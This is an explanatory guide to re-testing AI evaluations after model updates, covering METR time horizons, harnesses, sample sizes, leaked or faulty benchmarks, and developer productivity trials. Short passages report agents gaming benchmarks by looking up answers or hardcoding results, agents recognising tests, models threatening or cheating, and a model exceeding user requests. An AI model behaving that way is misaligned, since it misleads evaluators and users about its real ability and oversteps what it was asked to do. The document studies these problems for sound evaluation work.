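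Fixing flawed tasks in an evaluation can change its results. METR, which tests how well agents work on their own, reports a time horizon for each model. This is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the group expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised the description or the human time of another 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that an agent could pass by cheating.

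After the revision and a change of testing software, the estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's in the old version of the test and 59 times in the new one. Comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both versions. These estimates have wide confidence intervals, so the ratios are rough. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but accepts that they measure a slightly different quantity. If the accounting firm improves its tasks, it has to run both models on the improved set.

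### Separating the model from the harness

The firm has two models and two harnesses, which gives four combinations. Suppose it runs all of them on the same tasks and gets these success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| New model | 42% | 66% | 24 points |
| Gain from the new model | 12 points | 21 points | |

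The new model adds 12 points in the old harness and 21 in the new one, so the size of the improvement depends on the harness. Adding the separate gains of 12 points from the model and 15 from the harness to the original 30% would give 57%, but the two together reached 66%, nine points more. For example, the new harness might let the agent keep notes, and the new model might write more useful ones.

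A firm buying the whole new product should look at the rise from 30% to 66%. A firm that has built its own software around the old harness and can replace only the model should expect a gain closer to 12 points. Someone who tested only the old model with the old harness and the new model with the new harness might report that the new model had more than doubled the success rate, even though the new harness alone would have raised the old model's rate by 15 points.

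The effect of a harness can depend on the model. Kapoor and colleagues tried two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one harness would have favoured one company's models. Comparisons that held the harness constant were rare before this study, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

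METR's revision included a similar comparison, with tasks and testing software in place of models and harnesses. It moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. For OpenAI's o3, the four time horizons were:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. The four confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. Across the models it compared, METR attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. If METR had changed the tasks and the software together and measured only the result, it could not have separated their effects.

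### Setting the budget

A token or time limit that suited the old model may stop the new one before it finishes. The firm should test both models at the old limit, then at a higher one. If the new model does better only at the higher limit, its advantage depends on the extra tokens or time, and the firm can decide whether that advantage is worth the cost.

A dollar limit is a poor way to keep the test constant. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same money later bought five times as many tokens. Costs also vary widely between set-ups that perform almost equally. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other.

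The highest reasoning setting isn't always the best choice. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The firm can choose the settings using a few practice tasks that it then leaves out of the test. METR similarly picks a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set before running the main tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Both models should get the same amount of preparation, since a carefully tuned new model would probably beat a poorly tuned old one even if the two were equally capable.

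### Choosing the number of tasks

A small test can easily miss a gain of 12 points. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. When each model gets its own random sample of tasks, the approximate number needed is

tasks per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

An arm is one combination of model and harness, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two arms. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. For success rates of 30% and 42%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0144, or about 247 tasks per arm.

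Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number. Tasks that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference between them, so what matters is how often their results disagree:

tasks = 7.85 × (g + l − d²) ÷ d²

Here g is the share of tasks that only the new model passes, l is the share that only the old model passes, and d = g − l is the overall gain. In the table, d is always 12 points.

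| Only the new model passes | Only the old model passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29.4% | 17.4% | 247 |
| 22% | 10% | 167 |
| 17% | 5% | 112 |
| 12% | 0% | 58 |

In the top row, the two models' successes are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks per arm. Unrelated successes are unlikely in practice, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. In the third row, the firm needs 112 tasks and 224 runs, compared with 494 runs if each model had separate tasks. The firm won't know the rate of disagreement beforehand, but it can estimate it roughly with a pilot of 30 or 40 tasks.

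Showing that the model's gain depends on the harness takes much more data. With separate tasks in each arm, the firm would need about 900 tasks per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point difference between gains of 12 and 21. With 247 per arm, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −3 to 21 points, so the firm couldn't rule out that the model helps equally in both harnesses. It should still report both gains.

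Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, four arms of 247 tasks would cost about $1,800. Long tasks cost far more, and someone also has to write and check them.

### Repeating each task

Agents can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each task six times. The extra runs are informative only for tasks whose results can change between attempts. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

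Suppose the bookkeeping tasks divide in the same way, with a 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third. Running 100 tasks once each gives a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 5 percentage points. Running each task six times lowers it only to about 4.2 points. Running 600 different tasks once each, for the same money, would lower it to about 2 points.

Repeats are more useful when the firm cares about those particular tasks or needs to know whether the agent gets the same task right every time. The firm must then count every run, because the agent in this example succeeds in 50% of runs but would score 66% if a task counted as solved after any success in six tries.

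### Reading the transcripts and publishing the failures

Transcripts show whether an agent earned its score by doing the task as intended. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts for specific behaviours, then checked a sample by hand. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, they found eight cases where an agent had found the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

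In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The agent might have failed anyway, but a new harness that crashes less often could raise the score without any improvement in the model. The firm should also read a random sample of successes, because people tend to investigate only the results that disappoint them.

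Agents with equal scores can differ in ways that matter to a customer. An agent scores zero if it stops and admits it can't book a flight, but also if it books the flight with the wrong credit card, an error Kapoor and colleagues observed. An agent may also remark in its transcript that the task looks like a test, which matters most for safety results.

The published report should include failed reproductions, crashed runs, and excluded tasks, with the reason for each exclusion. Publishing only the arms that worked would have the same effect as posting the best of 20 screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues released all their transcripts, so other researchers can look for faults the team missed or apply a corrected scoring rule without paying for new runs.

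### When the old model is no longer available

If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the firm can't fill the first row of its two-by-two table. It can still run the new model in both harnesses and compare the 42% from the old harness with the published 30%. That suggests a gain of 12 points, provided that nothing else has changed since 2025, which the firm can no longer check. It can't measure the 21-point gain in the new harness.

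When METR revised its tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and partly because the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. To extend the trend back to GPT-2, it used the old estimates for the earliest models and marked them as such. It had tested two other models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks shortly before those models were withdrawn. Testing a model when its developer announces a retirement date would help anyone who expects to need a comparison later.

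Saved outputs can replace some of the missing runs. If the original researchers published their transcripts, the firm can score them again with the current rules and compare the two models task by task. But it can't learn from them how the old model would have behaved with a new prompt, tool or budget.

Another option is to re-run a different model from the old study, if one is still available. If that model used to score 40% and now scores 50%, a change in the set-up has probably made the test easier. But subtracting ten points from every new score would be risky, because a change of set-up can affect models differently. When METR ran the same old tasks in its new software, the estimate for GPT-4o fell by about a third and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by about a third. METR found the drop in GPT-4o's task scores statistically significant, but not the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

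Using an open-weight model avoids most of this trouble if somebody keeps a copy. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to save one where the licence allows and to record the hardware and software used, which can also affect a model's output.

### When the tasks have leaked

A new model's training data may include the evaluation's answers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one way to check. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem in the bug-fixing benchmark, with up to 15 exchanges per problem. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and the exact change that fixed the bug.

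This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points it added to their scores. Comparing a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends gives a better indication of the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a coding benchmark on which GPT-4 had perfect results on problems published before 5 September 2021 but solved none published later.

The accounting firm can write new tasks of the same kind, keep them private, and run both models on both sets. Suppose the old model scores 30% on the public tasks and 29% on the private ones, while the new model scores 66% and 48%. The old model's scores suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, so the new model's extra 18 points on the public tasks probably come from the leak. Its real gain over the old model is then about 19 points, rather than the 36 measured on the public tasks.

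Leaks can also come from the harness. The official harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this in the transcripts after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

### When the scoring is faulty

OpenAI meant *SWE-bench Verified* to correct the original benchmark, and paid engineers to review 1,699 of the original problems and keep 500 good ones. It later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. In one case, they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

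The faulty problems found in that audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Small gains above that level are weak evidence of greater skill, especially since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning contained details from the software's later release notes.

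OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If broken tasks could only make models fail, no model could have scored much above 70%, so some must have let models pass. OpenAI did find tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Its earlier audit was unlikely to catch this fault because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed.

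Agent benchmarks in other fields have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that faults in tasks or scoring can make performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms, so a reported 30% might really be 15%. TAU-bench, for example, counted empty responses as successes, so a new model could seem to improve by returning more of them. The paper proposes the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for designing tasks and scoring. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

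If the firm finds a fault, it should correct the scoring for both models and report the results before and after the correction. It can often rescore the results using the old transcripts. It should also decide which tasks to exclude without looking at which model passed them.

### When the test has become too easy

A saturated test, one that the best models nearly always pass, can still show that a new model no longer fails where an older one did. If the new model completes 98 of the 100 bookkeeping tasks, the firm knows how well it does those tasks. But the test can't show how much better the model is than another that completes 97, or how it would do on harder work.

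In its January revision, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped lower the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By February, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in a progress report, and from May it warned on its results page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

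The method of analysis also matters more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A re-test near the ceiling should therefore include results under more than one reasonable analysis.

When newer models saturate an evaluation, the remedy is to add harder tasks and keep enough of the old ones to connect the two versions of the evaluation. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged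 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Saturation on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence about how well models do work that needs judgment.

### When the model changes but its name does not

Sometimes users suspect that a model has changed even though nobody has announced a new version. In the best-known case, GPT-4's score on a prime-number task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in 2023. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime".

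Sayash Kapoor suggested to the magazine that this was roughly what had happened, and that GPT-4's default answer had changed from yes to no. If so, GPT-4 would have scored about 50% both times on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. This fits his and Narayanan's view that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

The distinction matters less to someone whose software relied on the old behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University who had built tools on GPT, told the magazine that when the behaviour changes unannounced, "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving". A company that has built on a model should re-test with the exact prompts it uses, and try other prompts as well if it wants to find out whether the model has lost an ability.

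Regular testing can catch some of these changes. A developer writing as NinjaHawk (2026) describes a small testing project in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project began about two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time, so those questions were poor at detecting small changes. NinjaHawk then chose 78 questions with mixed results and asked them daily with the same prompts, grading and harness.

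Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. These differences are well within chance, but the project could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more between ten-day periods. NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to see whether the test would notice them:

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy (± standard error) | Change in output tokens |
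|---|---|---|
| Reasoning lowered from high to medium | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Reasoning lowered from high to low | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 in place of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

The test could not reliably tell Opus 5.5 from its predecessor by accuracy, so it can't rule out a secret swap between models with a similar difference in accuracy. Answer length was a more sensitive measure, and it stayed fairly steady over the 30 days. That is some evidence against a large cut in reasoning, though a company could change other things without changing answer length. The questions came from science, mathematics and general-knowledge tests, so the results provide little evidence about long agent tasks.

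An audit of 80 questions, two of which NinjaHawk later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Such faults were probably more common because the questions had been chosen for their mixed results. NinjaHawk kept the other 78 questions unchanged, published the problems and checked separately how much they affected the results. This is better than quietly removing questions partway through.

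### Setting the verdicts beforehand

Before the first run, the firm should write down which arm its conclusion will depend on and which results would count as "holds", "weakened", "gone" or "cannot tell". The old finding was that the agent failed 70% of the tasks. The firm could count this effect as "gone" if it falls below one fifth of its original size, the threshold Queen and Zou used, and as "holds" if it stays above four fifths.

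| Verdict | Rule | New failure rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The whole 95% interval is above four fifths of the old rate | Above 56% |
| Weakened | The whole interval is between one fifth and four fifths | 14% to 56% |
| Gone | The whole interval is below one fifth | Below 14% |
| Cannot tell | The interval crosses a line, or a check on the test has failed | Any |

The lines are a choice, so a practical need should override them. If the accounting firm can tolerate one failure in 20, it should use 5% as the line for "gone". A small number of tasks is enough when the result is far from a line. Five failures in 100 tasks give an interval of about 2% to 11%, which counts as "gone" under the rules in the table, but ten failures give an interval of about 6% to 17%, which does not.

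With 247 tasks per arm, the new model in the new harness fails 34% of the time, with an interval of 28% to 40%, so the finding has weakened. In the old harness it fails 58% of the time, with an interval of 52% to 64%. That interval includes the 56% threshold, so the verdict is "cannot tell", even though the new model is clearly better than the old one. Settling it would take more than 2,000 tasks, and the firm would learn only whether the failure rate is just above or just below 56%, when the agent fails more than half its bookkeeping tasks either way.

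"Cannot tell" is also the right verdict if the old result could not be reproduced and the reason is unknown, if the new model had seen many of the answers, or if the scoring was too faulty to correct. Neither a high nor a low score from such a test shows whether the old finding still holds.

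## Repeating a study that involves people

An agent can repeat a task with no memory of the first try, but people remember, learn and change how they work, and they can refuse to take part. METR ran into all of these problems when it tried to find out whether AI tools still slowed down experienced software developers.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers between February and June 2025 as they worked on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

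Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Most of those who could used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

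so a positive result means that AI slowed people down. Across 246 tasks the result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and the researchers corrected for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

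Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers cautioned that AI might still save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that future models might speed up these same developers.

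### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. Together they supplied data on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
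|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. There is better evidence that the effect had changed since the first trial. If we treat the two trials as independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 31% lower for the returning developers than for the original 16, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference. Better AI is a likely one, but the ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who didn't, and the tasks were also different.

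### Why METR distrusted the new data

The main problem was selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those it is meant to represent. A growing share of developers told METR they were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

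Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take two hours with or without AI, and the other five take four hours alone and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 20, a saving of 33%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the remaining six take 14 hours alone and 12 with AI, and the measured saving is only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Someone who dislikes working without AI might do it for $150 but not for $50, so the cut probably made both kinds of selection worse. METR (2026) thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

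The last major problem was timekeeping, because some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while its user fixes another bug, counting all 40 minutes makes AI look slower than it is, but leaving out the minutes the user spent checking on the agent makes it look faster.

| Problem | Effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
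| Developers refuse to join | Probably too small |
| Developers withhold tasks | Probably too small |
| Lower pay | Probably too small, because more people refuse or withhold tasks |
| Several agents at once | Could go either way, depending on how people count their time |
| Developers abandon tasks they must do without AI | Too small, if they abandon the slowest ones |
| The quality of the work differs with and without AI | Could go either way |

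METR considered the last two problems less severe, although one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR concludes that its figures probably understate the true speed-up. This assumes that people who expect to gain more from AI really do gain more. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because the developers in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI helped them.

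A reanalysis of the follow-up data gives the assumption some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty.

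TFD also made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half the data were missing and that the missing half would have shown larger gains. This raised the estimated speed-up from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large speed-up and does not present 20% as a best guess. Selection fairly clearly lowered the original estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

### How both sides have misquoted the trials

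The two trials indicate that early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced developers on projects they knew well, and that this slowdown had probably shrunk or disappeared by late 2025. They don't establish how much time AI saves now, or how it affects beginners or whole companies. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration", though it adds that the method is now unreliable.

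People sceptical of AI have kept quoting the first result as if it were current. In July 2026, five months after METR published the follow-up, Sina ran an article titled *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". That figure isn't quite right even for early 2025, because taking 19% longer means getting about 16% less done per hour. Fortune cited the slowdown in an article about productivity across the economy, alongside the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI will make only 4.6% of tasks in the US economy more efficient. A study of sixteen people who maintain large open-source projects can't tell us much about the whole economy.

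Enthusiasts have misquoted the follow-up. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that it showed an 18% productivity boost. Those posts used the estimate for the ten returning developers and left out its wide interval and the 4% estimate for the 47 new developers. In a blog post citing METR's update, Moon (2026) wrote that the burden of proof had shifted to anyone who claims AI's impact is marginal. But the update's unreliable data don't establish a large effect either. The website VibeCodeHQ wrongly told readers that the follow-up "never happened".

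Favourable results are also applied too broadly. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the most repeated productivity figure in the sources it reviewed was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, made developers 55% faster. GitHub's own researchers had measured this on 95 developers doing a single exercise of about two hours.

### Do people still misjudge their speed-up?

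The first trial found that AI slowed the developers down by 19%, although they thought it had saved them 20% of their time. People often merge these two findings, the slowdown and the 39-percentage-point gap between belief and measurement. METR has re-tested the slowdown, if imperfectly, but nobody appears to have re-tested the gap in a comparable trial.

METR's survey, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), can't fill that gap because it measured only beliefs. METR asked 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. On one version of the question, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and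 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

These answers are weak evidence of real gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR thinks knowing about it probably made their answers more accurate, but the staff might have overcorrected.

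A broader review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), finds the same general pattern in research on AI coding assistants. Studies of perceived productivity report more positive results than studies that measure productivity objectively. But the two kinds of study involve different people and tasks, so the difference doesn't show how far off any one person's estimate was.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with the GitHub Copilot experiment, where developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Together, the two trials suggest that people's estimates can be far off in either direction, so subtracting 40 points from every new self-report would be unjustified.

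The follow-up trial may not be a reliable check on the gap between predicted and measured time savings, even though its developers also predicted their times before each task. If they withheld the tasks where AI helped most, the measured saving would be too small, and accurate developers would seem overconfident. A better model could also close the gap without improving anyone's judgment. Someone who always says "AI makes me 20% faster" was wrong in early 2025 but will be right once the tools save that much time.

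### What else changes between two trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance, in fields from biosecurity to education. Several said such studies are hard to repeat. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run," one said. A repeat needs new participants, and by the time they arrive, the users, the tasks and the control condition have all changed.

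Users get better at working with AI. One interviewee suggested that a complete beginner might gain almost nothing from AI at first but succeed after six months of practice. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. If a later group does better, part of the improvement may come from experience that would have helped them with the old model too. Giving some participants the old model, if it is still available, would separate the effect of experience from the effect of the new model.

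The tasks change because people do more of whatever AI speeds up. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four program changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a program change but doesn't speed up the documents, and the engineer starts making eight program changes a day.

| Day's work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
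|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 4 documents, 4 program changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| New: 4 documents, 8 program changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between these two figures. Repeating the study with the old tasks will tend to understate that gain, while using today's tasks will tend to overstate it. The gap between the two figures widens as AI improves. If a program change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on today's, and the gain in value is 124% under METR's assumption about how the two kinds of work combine. This may partly explain why people in the survey reported a much larger gain in speed than in value.

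Changes in the control condition are the easiest to overlook. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose that in 2025 a task took a developer 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A year later, the same task takes 120 minutes without AI, because the developer is out of practice, and 100 with it. The measured effect of AI on task time has gone from +19% to −17%. If the developer had not become slower without AI, the second result would have been zero.

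There is no evidence that this explains METR's results, but researchers can check for it by timing people without AI on tasks similar to the old ones. The control group's tools can also change. METR let developers use search engines when they couldn't use AI, although some search engines already had AI built in. A repeat of the Oxford trial, where most of the control group searched the web, would face the same problem.

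### Other designs and what they cost

METR lists six ways to keep studying the question. Each avoids some of the problems in the follow-up but gives something up.

| Design | What it improves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Higher cost per hour, and little evidence about long projects |
| Fixed tasks | Participants can't choose tasks that suit them | The tasks may not resemble their real work |
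| Randomising by person, so that each uses AI for everything or nothing | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial needs many more participants |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | People and firms that adopt AI may differ from those that don't |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and able to reach many kinds of worker | They measure beliefs |
| Tests of agents working alone | No participants to recruit | No evidence of what people do with the agent |

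METR has since run a study with a fixed task, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

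Nobody had to work without AI in this pilot, which removes the main reason developers refused the earlier trial. But the pilot only compares two models on one task, so it can't show whether developers do better with either model than without AI. A fixed task also can't easily re-test the 2025 slowdown, because one likely cause was the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. To keep that condition, METR would need to set tasks within projects that the participants already know.

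Another option is to compare how long people take with AI now with how long people took before they had it. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, suggests using METR's time-horizon tasks, which human experts have already been timed on. This avoids asking anyone to work without AI, but the tasks must not be in the new model's training data. The old times also come from different people, so the comparison lacks the protection of random assignment.

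Randomising by person sounds simple but is expensive. When the same developer does some tasks with AI and some without, differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel out. When each developer does only one or the other, they don't. If AI helps everyone equally, the number of developers needed for the same precision is multiplied by

1 + tasks per developer × (variance between developers ÷ variance between one developer's tasks)

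METR's first trial had about 15 tasks per developer. If the variance between developers is a quarter of the variance between tasks, METR would have needed 1 + 15 × 0.25 = 4.75 times as many developers, or 76 instead of 16. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, their pay would rise from about $72,000 to $342,000. People who have to avoid AI for weeks may also cheat. Even in the first trial, METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

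Observational data can cover far more people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than the firms' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. This finding is useful for a manager because a trial that times single tasks could miss it. The weakness is that a firm may adopt AI while making other changes, such as hiring or reorganising its teams.

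METR also gathered evidence inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examining performance data, staffing, computing power and employee surveys. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

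None of these designs is a close repeat of the first trial. METR might come closer by keeping the trial's structure but changing the odds of the coin flip. Developers objected to doing half their work without AI, so METR could ask them to do a fifth of it without AI instead. If the variation is the same in both groups, the number of tasks needed is proportional to 1 ÷ [p × (1 − p)], where p is the share done without AI. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 would require about 56% more tasks, or 1,250 instead of 800. Some developers would still refuse or hold tasks back. METR could ask them to list the withheld tasks with their estimated times, so that readers could see how much work the trial had missed.

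## Carrying safety results over to an updated model

Some safety results are warnings that a model misbehaved, for instance by threatening someone or cheating on a task. Others are reassurances that a model could not do something dangerous, or did not do it when it had the chance. Either kind can be wrong about the updated model.

| Old result | What it describes | How an update can undermine it |
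|---|---|---|
| "It misbehaved" | A tendency | Training removes the fault, or makes it worse |
| "It could not do that" | A limit on ability | The new model is more capable, or has better tools or a larger budget |
| "It did not do that" | Behaviour in the situations tested | Training changes the behaviour, or the model gets better at recognising tests |
| "It refused" | Safeguards | The developer changes them, or users find a way round them |

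A single update can improve some safety results and worsen others. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remained low.

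### What each mistake costs

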